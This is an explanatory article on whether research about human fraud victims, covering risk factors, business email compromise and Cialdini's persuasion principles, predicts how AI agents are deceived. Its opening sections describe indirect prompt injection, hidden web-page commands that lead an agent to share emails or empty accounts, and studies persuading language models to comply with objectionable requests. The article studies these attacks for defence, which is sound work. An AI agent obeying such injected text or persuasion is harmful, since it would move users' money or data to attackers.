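# Do the risk factors for human fraud victims predict which persuasion tactics deceive AI agents?

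## What would it mean for human fraud research to predict how agents are deceived?

A thief spends a week reading the mail of a building firm's regular supplier, then emails the firm's accounts clerk, posing as the supplier. The thief writes that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and asks for payment of an open invoice by four o'clock. The invoice number and amount are correct. Some clerks pay, while others stop the fraud by calling the supplier on the number already on file.

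Suppose the firm gives the clerk's mailbox and payment rights to a language agent, meaning a language model that carries out a user's task through tools such as a browser, email or payments. The agent reads the same email, finds the invoice in the ledger, and either pays or does not. Researchers have studied people in the clerk's position for decades, but agents only since about 2025. The question is whether the older evidence helps predict what the agent will do.

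### Names for the fraud and for the attack

The clerk's case is business email compromise, a fraud in which someone posing as an executive, colleague or supplier gets an employee to send money or data. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), an annual count of internet crime complaints in the United States, defines it a little more narrowly, as the takeover of an email account, phone number or meeting application to move money. An earlier FBI notice, *Business Email Compromise*, also includes requests for employees' tax forms and cryptocurrency wallets. It advises businesses to confirm any change of account details through a second channel. The clerk with the telephone did this kind of check, called out-of-band verification, in which a request is confirmed through a separate channel that the requester does not control.

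The FBI counts every complaint from a person aged 60 or over as elder fraud, whatever the method. In 2025 it received 201,266 such complaints, with $7.7 billion in losses. Researchers often define the category differently. In *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) separate fraud by strangers from financial abuse by relatives and friends. Fraud by strangers is closer to what an agent faces when it reads messages from outside.

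Social engineering, the wider term, means using deception rather than a technical exploit to get a target to act against its own interest, or that of the person or firm it works for. Every definition in the *social engineering* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, has a person as the target.

Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Attackers can put such text in web pages, emails, documents or the output of a tool, which *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classes as indirect prompt injection. Fortune (2025) gives the example of commands on a web page, invisible to a human reader, that cause an agent to share its user's emails or empty a bank account. Deceiving an agent can do more harm than deceiving a chatbot because the agent can use tools to take actions such as sending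 a payment. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools as the main bridge between a model's reasoning and the outside world.

People disagree about whether prompt injection is a kind of social engineering. *Understanding prompt injections*, by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, says it is and compares it to phishing, the use of fake messages to get people to hand over information. The Decoder, a technology news site, has called the comparison with scams misleading. In the payment email example, if the firm has told its agent to pay open invoices, the thief doesn't need to inject any instruction. The agent carries out its user's order on false information, much as the clerk would. Hidden text on a web page replaces the user's task with a new one. It works because a model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text, a problem the clerk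 doesn't have. Human fraud research should therefore be more useful for understanding false invoices than hidden commands, though the two kinds of attack are becoming harder to separate. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

The usual measure of deception is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent takes the action the attacker wanted. For example, OpenAI describes an injected email that worked in 50% of its tests. This rate can mislead on its own, because an agent that never pays anybody scores zero. A sound test must therefore also check for over-refusal, which is refusing legitimate requests because they resemble fraud. *ScamWorld* (2026), which tests web agents on reconstructed fraud sites, does this by including honest sites. Some tests also ask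 the agent directly whether a message is a scam. The recognition-action gap is the difference between how often the agent can identify a scam when asked and how often it avoids the scam while working.

### Seven principles of persuasion

A persuasion tactic is a property of the message or setting meant to raise compliance, such as claimed authority or a deadline. The best-known catalogue comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. On his company's page, Influence At Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, Cialdini describes seven principles as shortcuts that people fall back on when they have too much to weigh. Cialdini is also a co-author of a paper that tries the seven on language models, by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, which gives each a short definition. In plain words they are:

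- Authority: people follow those who seem to be experts or officials. A stranger in uniform gets change for a parking meter more easily than one in casual clothes.
- Commitment, also called consistency: people who have agreed to something small tend to agree to something larger that fits with it. Householders who had put a road-safety card in the window were readier to accept an ugly billboard on the lawn.
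- Liking: people say yes to those who resemble them, praise them or work with them. Negotiators who begin by finding something in common reach agreement more often.
- Reciprocity: a favour creates a debt. A waiter who leaves a mint with the bill gets a bigger tip.
- Scarcity: people want more of what is running out. Concorde tickets sold briskly the day after British Airways announced the end of its London to New York flights.
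- Social proof: people look to what others do. Knowledge@WPCarey (2007), a business school magazine, illustrates it with the hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels, a request that carries more weight if most guests already do.
- Unity: people favour those they count as "us". Someone who would refuse a stranger a loan may lend to a sister.

The payment email uses several of these. The four o'clock deadline makes time scarce, and the clerk's many past payments to this supplier are a kind of commitment. But the correct invoice number and the genuine mailbox fit none of the seven, because they serve as false evidence that the request is legitimate. A clerk who was immune to flattery and deadlines could still pay because of that evidence, and so could an agent, so a comparison of persuasion tactics covers only part of what makes a fraud succeed.

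### Victims and messages

A risk factor is a property of the victim, or of the victim's situation, that goes with a higher chance of being defrauded, while a tactic is a property of the message. The question is therefore whether facts about victims predict facts about messages. The FBI's categories show how loosely the two can be connected. The FBI defines "elder fraud" by the victim and "business email compromise" by the method, and 4,566 of the complaints in 2025 fell under both.

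The prediction makes sense only if some victims respond to some tactics more than other victims do. In each of two invented worlds, a fraudster tries either a friendly approach or an official-looking one. The figures are the chances that the target complies.

| | Friendly approach | Official-looking approach |
|---|---|---|
| World 1, lonely target | 4% | 8% |
| World 1, other target | 2% | 4% |
| World 2, lonely target | 8% | 4% |
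| World 2, other target | 2% | 4% |

In World 1, loneliness is a real risk factor because it doubles the chance of compliance. But that chance is a number for the victim multiplied by a number for the message, so the official approach is more effective by the same factor whoever answers the phone. Knowing that a target is lonely helps a fraudster decide whom to call, but not what to say. In World 2, the best approach depends on the target, which statisticians call an interaction. Without an interaction, even well-established risk factors can't be used to predict which tactic will work best.

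Real data contain hints of interactions between risk factors and tactics. *Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could not raise $2,000 in a month were more likely to lose money to scams that promised a reward, but less likely to respond to scams that made a threat. This is only suggestive, because a type of scam combines many tactics, and losing money is a later step than responding.

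It also isn't obvious what the "victim" is when an agent is deceived. The closest equivalent is a particular model with particular tools, instructions and supervision. Whether such a system has risk factors at all is an empirical question.

### Three ways the prediction could hold

The simplest prediction, which leaves out the victim's characteristics, is that tactics rank in a similar order of effectiveness for people and agents. To test it, researchers would compare each tactic with a similar message that lacks it, measure how much the tactic increases compliance, and rank the tactics separately for people and agents. With only seven tactics, the rank correlation would have to be roughly 0.79 or more to be statistically significant at the 5% level. There is some reason to expect agreement. Meincke and colleagues do not know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they think the most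 plausible explanation is that models learn social patterns from human text, such as deferring to experts and returning favours, and that later training on human ratings rewards cooperative answers. They also warn that the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle, and that nobody should treat their results as a general ranking. If rewording can change the order for models, a match with the human ranking may be due to the wording.

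Another version holds that the conditions that make people vulnerable to fraud have counterparts in agents. A person with nobody to talk to about an offer might correspond to an agent that runs with no human to consult, and a person who has never heard of a scam might correspond to a model whose training data contained no examples of it. Such pairings are easy to invent, so each needs an experiment that changes the condition in the agent and keeps the attack the same. The pairing gains support if the attack success rate moves in the direction the human research predicts.

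The most practically useful version is that the remedies that protect people also protect agents. OpenAI relies on this idea when it compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds and whom some customers will try to mislead. It advises developers to ask what controls a human in that job would have and to build those. This could be good advice even if the claims about tactics and conditions were both false. A cap on refunds limits the loss no matter who is deceived or why, so its success with agents would not be evidence that people and agents share a weakness. Training the target to spot deception is more informative because it can work only by changing how the target responds to the message.

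### Exposure and susceptibility

All three versions have a measurement problem, because a count of victims mixes exposure with susceptibility. Exposure is how often a person or agent encounters fraud attempts. Susceptibility is the chance that they comply when they encounter one.

DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, in *Exposed to Scams*, sort the targets of fraud into people who never engage, people who engage and then stop, and people who engage and lose money. That gives a simple chain:

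losses per year = contacts per year × share engaged with × share of those that end in a loss

Susceptibility is the product of the last two terms. An example with two hypothetical people shows what can go wrong when a researcher observes only the left-hand side.

| | Contacts a year | Engages with | Loses money once engaged | Susceptibility | Losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 200 | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.4 |
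| Person B | 50 | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 0.2 |

B is twice as susceptible as A but loses money half as often, because four times as many fraudsters contact A. A survey that asks only who lost money will find people like A, and whatever they have in common will look like susceptibility, even if it is only a habit of answering the phone. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues treat answering unknown calls and entering sweepstakes as behaviour that raises exposure, and they consider loneliness and lack of savings separately.

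In real cases, the terms in the table are not independent. Fraudsters choose whom to pursue, and if they pursue people who seem easy to fool, susceptibility raises exposure. The rates also depend on who is sampled. DeLiema, Li and colleagues surveyed 1,375 people who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. About half had responded to the fraudster, and 43% of those who responded lost money. That engagement rate is far above the 1% or 2% in the table, presumably because few people report a call they hung up on. AARP, the American organisation for older people, estimates that nine in ten Americans met a fraud attempt within a year, so people differ mainly in how many attempts they meet, not in whether they meet any.

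In tests on agents, by contrast, researchers deliver the attack every time, so exposure is fixed and the attack success rate measures susceptibility to that attack. The comparable human study is an experiment in which researchers send the fake message themselves. The share of people who lost money last year isn't comparable, because it reflects the whole chain from exposure to loss.

Exposure matters again once an agent is deployed. A clerk who falls for 5% of fraudulent requests and receives 40 in a year makes two bad payments. An agent that falls for only 1%, but handles mail for many firms and receives 10,000 fraudulent requests in a year, makes 100.

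## Which people lose money to fraud, and how firm are the risk factors?

Official figures show older people losing far more to internet crime than younger people. These are the FBI's counts for 2025, with the average loss worked out for each age group:

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
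| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.75 billion | $38,500 |

People aged 60 and over filed about a quarter of the complaints that gave an age, close to their share of the US population, but accounted for 46% of the losses. The average loss rises with every decade of age. This pattern would be expected if older people have more savings for fraudsters to take, so the dollar totals are weak evidence that older people are easier to fool.

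Losses among people over 60 rose 59% in one year, according to HousingWire, a housing news site, and $3.52 billion of the 2025 total went to investment fraud. A separate count by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rose from $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024 for the same age group, according to FOX 13's *FTC finds spike in reported losses from fraud among seniors*. Because many victims never report, the FTC estimates that the real total is between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. Given this uncertainty, researchers can't establish who the victims are from complaints, and they have looked for other ways to find them.

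### Victims who do not report

The US Postal Inspection Service intercepts envelopes on their way to mail-fraud operations, so it knows the addresses of people who sent money. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, surveyed 934 of these known victims, whose average age was 74.7. They looked for characteristics associated with the number of frauds people reported in the survey and with the number of mail-fraud incidents inspectors observed in 2022 and 2023.

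| Characteristic | Self-reported frauds | Observed mail frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Buying lottery tickets | More | More |
| Willingness to take financial risks | More | More |
| Answering unknown callers, talking to telemarketers, opening all mail | More | No significant link |
| Loneliness | More | No significant link |
| Being non-Hispanic White | Fewer | No significant link |
| Being more active online | Fewer | No significant link |
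| Being female | No significant link | More |
| Less social engagement | No significant link | More |

Only buying lottery tickets and taking financial risks were associated with both the inspectors' count and the self-reported count. DeLiema and colleagues conclude that self-reports measure actual victimisation imperfectly. That is fair, but the two counts also cover different frauds. The inspectors saw only payments sent by mail, while the survey also asked about investments, romance and charities. Someone who often answers unknown callers could lose a lot of money without mailing any payments for the inspectors to see.

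The longer paper on this survey, which DeLiema and colleagues restricted to the 823 respondents aged 60 or over, gives effect sizes for the self-reported count. More than a third of these known victims reported no fraud in the past year. Some had presumably forgotten, were ashamed, or still didn't know they had been defrauded. But the inspectors had collected some of the addresses as early as July 2021, more than a year before the survey, and the letters were addressed to "Postal Customer", so someone else in the household may have replied. That proportion is therefore an upper limit on the share of victims who failed to report a fraud from that year.

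### A mock scam by telephone

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) ran a mock scam instead of relying on self-report. They invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and contacted 644 older adults around Chicago, with an average age of 85.6, by letter, by email where they had an address, and with up to two phone calls. A live agent told those who answered the phone that there was suspicious activity on the file behind their Social Security and Medicare benefits, and asked them to verify it. The participants did not know about the experiment in advance. They belonged to a long-running study of ageing, so the researchers already had their cognitive test results.

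Most people, 441 of the 644, neither answered nor called back. Another 97 talked to the agent but were sceptical and gave nothing away. The remaining 106, or 16.4%, went along without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of them gave personal information. Almost 5% of the whole sample gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. In questionnaires, only 8.8% of the same people had ever reported being a victim of fraud. Going along with a phone call isn't the same as losing money, but the agent used none of the pressure real fraudsters apply.

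The 16.4% reflects both exposure (whether people spoke to the agent) and susceptibility (whether they then went along). Of the 203 people who spoke to the agent, 52% went along, so the main protection in this sample was not answering the phone.

The 106 people who went along and the 97 sceptics all heard the pitch, so comparing them can show what makes people susceptible. Those who went along answered 72.8% of financial literacy questions correctly, against 80.0% for the sceptics. They also scored 0.31 points worse on a seven-point scale of scam awareness, and 14.2% of them had dementia, against 4.1% of the sceptics. Age, education, loneliness, depression and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. When Yu and colleagues excluded everyone with dementia, scam awareness was still lowest among those who went along, but the differences in financial literacy and cognition were no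 longer significant. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it doesn't rule out smaller effects of loneliness or trust.

### Exposure habits

Surveys also link fraud to habits that bring people into contact with fraudsters. DeLiema and colleagues asked how often respondents opened advertising mail, entered sweepstakes, answered unknown callers and stayed on the line with telemarketers, and averaged the answers on a four-point scale. Each extra point was associated with 44% more self-reported frauds.

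In *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults*, Ueno, Arakawa and colleagues (2022) found something similar in Kyoto. "Special fraud" is what Japanese police call scams in which a stranger, usually on the telephone, poses as a relative or an official. The researchers compared 56 older victims who had gone to the police with 99 older people who had never been victims. On a scale from 0 to 3, the victims averaged 2.16 for picking up the phone as soon as it rings, against 1.35 for the others. However, the victims were recalling how they had behaved before the fraud, and hindsight may have widened the gap.

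One well-known study of susceptibility may have measured exposure instead. In *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults*, Han, Barnes and colleagues (2021) matched 296 Black and 296 White adults without dementia by age, education, sex and cognition. They expected the Black participants to be more susceptible because of the strain of structural inequality. Each person's susceptibility score was their average rating, from 1 to 7, of five statements. The Black participants were less susceptible by 0.25 points after adjustment, which is equivalent to being 16 years younger. Differences in discrimination, income, and financial and health literacy did not explain the gap, and its size did not depend on trust, risk aversion or loneliness.

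The scores for the individual statements suggest a simpler explanation. White participants scored 1.19 points higher on one of the five, "I feel I have to answer the phone whenever it rings". Averaged over all five statements, that is 0.24 points, which accounts for the whole unadjusted difference between the groups (0.23), because the differences on the other four roughly cancel out. So the study gives good evidence that the older Black adults in this sample were less inclined to answer unknown callers, but very little evidence about how they would respond to a caller after answering.

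Some earlier surveys found more financial exploitation among older Black adults. Han and colleagues distinguish exposure to fraud from susceptibility to it, and suggest that heavier targeting of Black communities explains the finding. Their own sample was 82% women and better educated than average, so their own result may not apply to the wider population.

### Earlier victimisation

People who have lost money to fraud once often do so again. DeLiema and colleagues found that the 16,903 usable entries in the first list from the postal inspectors covered 2,857 different addresses, or about six intercepted payments per address. Hu, Andrade and Chen (2025), in *Who's at Risk and Why?*, analysed 8,151 people aged 57 and over in China and found that earlier fraud was associated with more exposure to fraud, with the type of victimisation and with the amount lost.

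Some of this must be due to exposure. The FBI describes "recovery scams", in which fraudsters contact people who have already lost money and offer to get it back. But some evidence suggests that past victims are also more willing to respond. Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021), in *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams*, showed 210 American adults the same five messages and advertisements, four fraudulent and one genuine, so exposure was equal. Past victims reported a stronger intention to respond. This result is based on averages that include the genuine advertisement, which was for face masks, so it may partly reflect a general willingness to buy things.

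In the mock government scam, by contrast, past victims were no more likely to go along with it. Of those who went along, 6.7% had reported earlier fraud, compared with 12.6% of the sceptics, but the difference was not significant.

### Cognition and education

*The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (Judges, Gallant and colleagues, 2017) is an Ontario study often cited for the claim that weaker cognition leads to being defrauded. The researchers surveyed 151 people over 60 who managed their own finances and had no diagnosis of cognitive impairment, and 51 said they had been victims of fraud. The victims scored 0.65 standard deviations lower than the others on overall cognitive ability, and lower on language, memory and attention. In a model that also included two personality traits, only cognition predicted victimisation.

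The paper states that a 10-point drop in the cognitive score makes a person about 11 times more likely to be a victim, but its own odds ratio of 0.93 per point implies that such a drop roughly doubles the odds. More seriously, participants rated their own memory and attention on a questionnaire after the fraud, rather than taking a cognitive test. Losing money to a fraudster might well make a person rate these abilities lower.

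Studies that tested cognition directly find a link in the same direction. Han and colleagues gave participants 18 cognitive tests, and each standard unit of better performance went with a susceptibility score 0.39 points lower. A systematic review by Shang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, cites a correlation of −0.30 between overall cognition and susceptibility. Both results rely on questionnaires about attitudes and habits, not on what people did when a fraudster called.

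Cognition may also affect exposure and loss in opposite directions. In the Chinese data, people with better memory for events had more exposure to fraud, while people with better general mental functioning lost less money. Perhaps sharper people are busier and so meet more fraudsters. If so, a simple count of victims would understate how much cognitive decline matters. Risk may also not rise steadily as cognition declines. *Extended editorial* (2025), on fraud in ageing societies, describes mild and moderate dementia as riskier than severe dementia, because by the severe stage someone else usually manages the money.

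The evidence on education is inconsistent. In Kyoto, each additional year of schooling was associated with 18% lower odds of being a victim, but Nolte and colleagues found that more educated people had a stronger intention to respond to scams. Ueno and colleagues cite two earlier American studies, one linking fraud to less education and the other to more. The Ontario survey, the postal survey and the mock scam found no significant effect of education. In the mock scam, specific knowledge of finance and of scams seemed more useful than years of schooling, but this does not establish whether teaching people about scams protects them.

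### Loneliness and depression

Among the postal fraud victims, each extra point on a three-point loneliness scale went with 46% more self-reported frauds, one of the larger effects in the survey. An obvious explanation is that a friendly stranger offers more to someone who has no company. Han and colleagues also found an association between loneliness and their susceptibility score.

However, loneliness did not predict the frauds that postal inspectors observed, and in the mock scam the people who went along were about as lonely as everyone else (2.3 against 2.2 for the sceptics on a five-point scale). Loneliness may matter for frauds that build a relationship over weeks but not for a short call about benefits. The causation may also run the other way, since losing one's savings to a supposed friend is isolating. We can't tell which explanation is right from surveys that measure loneliness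 and fraud at the same time.

Contact with other people does not reliably protect either. In the postal survey, living with others and asking trusted people for financial advice made no difference to self-reported fraud. DeLiema and colleagues suggest this is because fraudsters tell victims to keep the offer secret, or because victims sometimes first hear of the scheme from a friend. The Kyoto victims went out less, and each step down on a four-step scale of how often people went out multiplied the odds of victimisation by 2.78. But most of these frauds began with a call, which people who stay at home are more likely to answer. In China, more socially active people were more exposed to fraud but lost less, which may be why studies that count only victims disagree about whether social contact protects.

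The findings on depression are also mixed. Both of the American studies that disagreed about education found more depression among victims, and Shang and colleagues report a positive correlation between depression and susceptibility. But Yu and colleagues found no difference, with the same median number of symptoms in all three groups.

### Trust and personality

Trusting people do not seem to be easier victims of fraud. In Ontario, victims and non-victims did not differ significantly on a general question about whether other people can be trusted, or on a combined score for trust in six groups, from family to strangers. Yu and colleagues also found no difference in trust, and Han and colleagues found no association between trust and their susceptibility score. Shang and colleagues mention a study suggesting that credulity, or believing things too easily, matters more than general trust.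 This seems plausible, since a person can trust others in general and still check a story.

The Ontario victims scored 0.39 standard deviations lower on honesty-humility, a trait that covers fairness and lack of greed. They also scored about 0.36 standard deviations lower on conscientiousness (the paper prints 0.036, which doesn't match its test statistic). Neither trait predicted victimisation once the model included self-rated cognition. Victims did not differ significantly in agreeableness, although the researchers had expected them to score higher.

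Other traits have appeared in single studies. Nolte and colleagues found that people who act rashly in a good mood had a stronger intention to respond to scams. In Kyoto, each extra point of confidence that "I will not be scammed" was associated with 3.24 times the odds of having been a victim. Hindsight is also a problem here, because people who have just lost money probably remember themselves as overconfident. But even when they described themselves after the fraud, victims were more confident than people who had never been victims.

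### Financial risk-taking and money worries

Willingness to take financial risks has better support than any personality trait, because it was associated with both self-reported and observed frauds in the postal survey. Each step on a five-point scale was associated with 14% more self-reported frauds, or about 69% more from one end of the scale to the other. Buying lottery products was associated with 50% more. Both results come from people who had already paid a mail fraud, and half of the sample reported a prize, sweepstakes or grant scam. People who like lotteries would naturally respond to fake ones, but this is little evidence of how they would respond to a threat from the tax office. In Kyoto, where most victims encountered someone posing as an official, choices between hypothetical gambles did not distinguish victims from non-victims.

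People with money worries also report more fraud. In the postal survey, those who doubted that they could find $2,000 in an emergency reported 30% more frauds. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) followed 304 people from a large US panel survey who had answered six questions about their financial awareness and worries in 2018, and checked who reported fraud in 2022. Because the questions came before the fraud, the study did not rely on victims' memories of their earlier worries. Each additional point on the scale, which runs from 6 to 18, multiplied the odds of reporting fraud by 1.62. Only 19 people became victims, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

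### Does risk rise with age?

In their editorial *Age differences in trust and fraud*, Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024) conclude that researchers have reached no consensus on whether older adults are more susceptible to fraud. Han and colleagues found that susceptibility scores rose by about 0.26 points per decade of age, or 0.16 after adjusting for cognition. DeLiema and colleagues cite a study of 20 years of responses to scam letters, in which older victims were more likely to be repeat victims. By contrast, Shang and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and found no evidence that older adults are more common among victims of online fraud than other age groups. Nolte and colleagues found no age difference in willingness to respond to the COVID-19 messages, and older adults saw fewer benefits in them than younger adults did.

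Shang and colleagues set out the best-known objection to the idea that older people are easily deceived, which comes from the psychologist Michael Ross and colleagues. Younger adults are better than older adults at remembering to do what they intended in laboratory tests, but older adults are better at this in everyday life. Ross and colleagues argue that experience, lifestyle and more careful buying habits may make up for declining memory. In their view, psychologists have inferred from older people's poorer laboratory results that they are more vulnerable to fraud, without showing that they are victims more often.

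Much of the disagreement about age comes from the type of fraud studied, so studies with opposite findings can both be right. In 2024, people aged 60 and over were five times more likely than younger people to report losing money to a tech support scam, according to the FTC (2025). In Japan, 88% of the individual victims of special fraud in 2021 were 65 or over. But for sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images, the FBI received 22,061 reports from people in their twenties and 6,121 from people over 60.

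The age pattern also depends on whether researchers count complaints or losses. Nolte and colleagues cite official figures on COVID-19 fraud in which people in their thirties filed the most complaints, while people over 80 had the highest median loss, at $1,000. Scammers may also target older people more often, which could explain a higher number of victims among them. DeLiema and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sent automated replies to online scammers, and the scammers preferred to engage with a persona written as an older widow.

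Under-reporting could hide a real age effect if older victims are more likely to forget the fraud or to conceal it for fear of losing their independence. It could also create a false age effect if younger victims of small frauds don't bother to complain, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

Finally, some of the samples could hardly have detected an age effect. The postal survey found no difference in self-reported fraud between people in their sixties and people over 80, but everyone on its list had already paid a fraudster, so it could show who pays more often but not who becomes a victim. The mock scam had too few younger participants for a useful comparison. In the study by Leguizamon and colleagues, the odds ratio for age was 1.01 per year, which looks like no effect, but the confidence interval over ten years runs from a third lower odds to almost double.

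### How the factors compare

| Factor | How firm is it? | Exposure or susceptibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering unknown callers and similar habits | Robust in self-reports, but not in observed mail fraud | Mainly exposure |
| Earlier victimisation | Robust as a predictor of further fraud | Both, in unknown proportions |
| Financial risk-taking and lottery play | Robust among mail-fraud victims | Probably susceptibility to offers of gain |
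| Weaker cognition | Fairly robust in direction, uncertain in size | Susceptibility, while good memory may raise exposure |
| Low scam awareness | Supported by a behavioural experiment | Susceptibility |
| Money worries | Supported, with few victims in the one study over time | Probably susceptibility |
| Loneliness and depression | Contested | Unclear |
| Education | Contested, with effects in both directions | Unclear |
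| Age | Contested, and dependent on the type of fraud | Both, and savings affect the size of the loss |
| Low honesty-humility and conscientiousness | Weak, from one small study | Unclear |
| General trust | No effect in three studies | Neither, so far |

Even the firmer factors are poor at picking out individual victims. Together, all the characteristics in the postal survey explained 23% of the variation in self-reported fraud. In the study by Leguizamon and colleagues, 12.5% of the people with the most financial worries later reported fraud, compared with 1.9% of those with the fewest. That is a large difference between groups, but seven out of eight people in the most worried group reported no fraud.

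## Why do employees pay fraudulent invoices and transfer requests?

Most of the victims in those surveys lost their own money, often to a stranger with an offer or a threat. An employee who pays a false invoice is spending the firm's money, and paying invoices is part of the job. The FBI receives relatively few complaints of business email compromise, but the losses are large:

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
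|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

In 2025 this fraud accounted for 2.5% of all complaints and 15% of all losses. Only investment fraud caused larger losses. Phishing and spoofing led to almost eight times as many complaints, but the average loss was about $1,100.

A few very large thefts raise the average loss from business-email compromise. Simpson and Moore, in *Empirical Analysis of Losses from Business-Email Compromise*, analysed 7,925 thefts and attempted thefts that victims reported to the FBI in the first nine months of 2017. The median loss in a successful theft was $35,000, less than a third of the mean. Thefts of more than $1 million made up 1.4% of the successful cases but accounted for 31% of the money lost.

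### From research to transfer

The thief has done most of the work before the building firm's clerk reads the email about the supplier's new bank account, starting with research. Kroll (2013), a consultancy that investigates corporate fraud, described how fraudsters used company websites, LinkedIn profiles and casual remarks by receptionists to find out who reported to which executive, which banks a company used, and who was on holiday. Holiday dates are useful because a manager who is away is unlikely to see the clerk in person and deny having sent the request.

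The thief then needs a believable sender. The easiest method is to put a familiar name on an unrelated email address, which can work because many email programs don't display the address (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019, *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise*). Other fraudsters register a domain that looks almost the same as the real one, or forge the real address and direct replies elsewhere. The most convincing method is to steal a password and write from the real mailbox, so the clerk has no false address to notice.

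A criminal with access to someone's email account can wait for a suitable payment to come up. *Business email compromise*, a systematic review by Almutairi, Kang and Alhashimy (2025), describes a theft from the Treasure Island homeless charity in June 2021. Criminals got into a bookkeeper's email account, altered an existing invoice, and diverted $625,000 to an account they controlled. Spam filters missed the message because it came from a legitimate address and had none of the usual marks of phishing.

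Next, the thief gives the clerk new bank details for the supplier. If the clerk saves them in the supplier's permanent record, payments for later invoices may also go to the thief, without another email. Payments are usually bank transfers, which made up 86% of the transactions in the business email compromise complaints the FBI received in 2025.

The thief now needs time to move the money, and usually gets it, because the firm doesn't notice anything is wrong until the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. In March 2025 a property buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, following emailed instructions that seemed to come from the title company, the firm handling the sale. The account's owner was a victim of a different scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the money frozen. Across all types of fraud, its recovery team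 tried to stop $1.16 billion in 2025 and froze 58% of it.

Simpson and Moore found that victims lost money in 77% of cases where the receiving bank was in another country, compared with 56% where it was in the same country. Overall, 53% of the reported thefts succeeded. Many of the thefts counted as failures were payments that an employee had made and a bank then blocked or returned, and employees who deleted the email mostly don't appear in the data, so the 53% is not an attack success rate.

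### Three versions of the fraud

| | Who the thief poses as | What the thief asks for | Who is likely to notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive impersonation | The chief executive or another senior person | An urgent, often confidential transfer | The real executive, or whoever reviews the accounts |
| Supplier-invoice fraud | A known supplier | Payment of an invoice to a new account | The supplier, when the payment is overdue |
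| Payroll diversion | A colleague | Salary payments to a new account | The colleague, on payday |

The FBI's annual table puts all of these scams in a single row, so it doesn't show which version costs the most. The scams rely on persuasion to different degrees. Executive impersonation uses authority and usually a deadline, and Almutairi and colleagues argue that employees are reluctant to check an order from someone so far above them. *Business Email Compromise*, an advice page from Montgomery County, Maryland, describes video calls in which fraudsters use a deepfake of a senior officer to persuade employees to drop their doubts.

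Supplier-invoice fraud and payroll diversion can work without any of this, because people and companies do change banks and someone in the office has to update the records. Wells Fargo's guidance for business customers, *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)*, warns about both schemes.

### What the emails contain

Cidon and colleagues classified 3,000 real attack emails, chosen at random from their collection, by what the sender wanted. Requests for a wire transfer made up 46.9%, and 40.1% asked the recipient to click on a link. Another 12.2% only tried to start a conversation, for example by asking whether the recipient was free for an urgent task. The other 0.8% asked for personal data, such as tax forms.

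About 60% of the emails contained no link, so conventional filters had little to detect. They also contained little persuasion. The examples in the paper are a few lines long and contain a familiar name, a mention of a payment or task, and some urgency. None offers a favour, compliments the recipient or claims that other people have already agreed.

The emails that only start a conversation look a little like a use of Cialdini's commitment principle, since someone who has answered "yes, I'm here" has already agreed to something small. In the vast majority of these cases, the thief asked for a transfer after the employee replied. But a first message like this also easily shows the thief who answers, so its popularity doesn't prove that commitment persuades employees to pay.

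In a separate sample of attacks from 50 companies, the sender posed as the chief executive in 42.9% and as someone outside senior management, finance and human resources in 48.1%. More than half of the recipients were also outside those groups, so a firm that trains or protects only its accounts department leaves out many of the people who receive these emails.

These figures probably overstate the importance of authority in business email compromise as a whole. The researchers, most of whom worked for the email security company Barracuda Networks, studied only outsiders posing as employees. That excludes thieves who write from a hijacked account and many who pose as suppliers, and those thieves have the least need to invoke a chief executive.

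Collections of fraudulent emails show what fraudsters send, but not what works. *Unmasking persuasion in phishing*, a content analysis of phishing emails in general, found that the most common pairing in subject lines was authority with distraction. Fraudsters may use that pairing because it works or because they copy each other, and only experiments can show which explanation is right.

### A request that fits the job

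Supplier-invoice fraud needs little persuasion because most of the fraudulent email is true. Suppose a building firm has ordered materials, owes the money, and plans to pay this week. The fraudster only has to convince the firm's clerk that the supplier has changed banks. This is much easier than promising a stranger lottery winnings, where the fraudster has to invent the reason for sending money.

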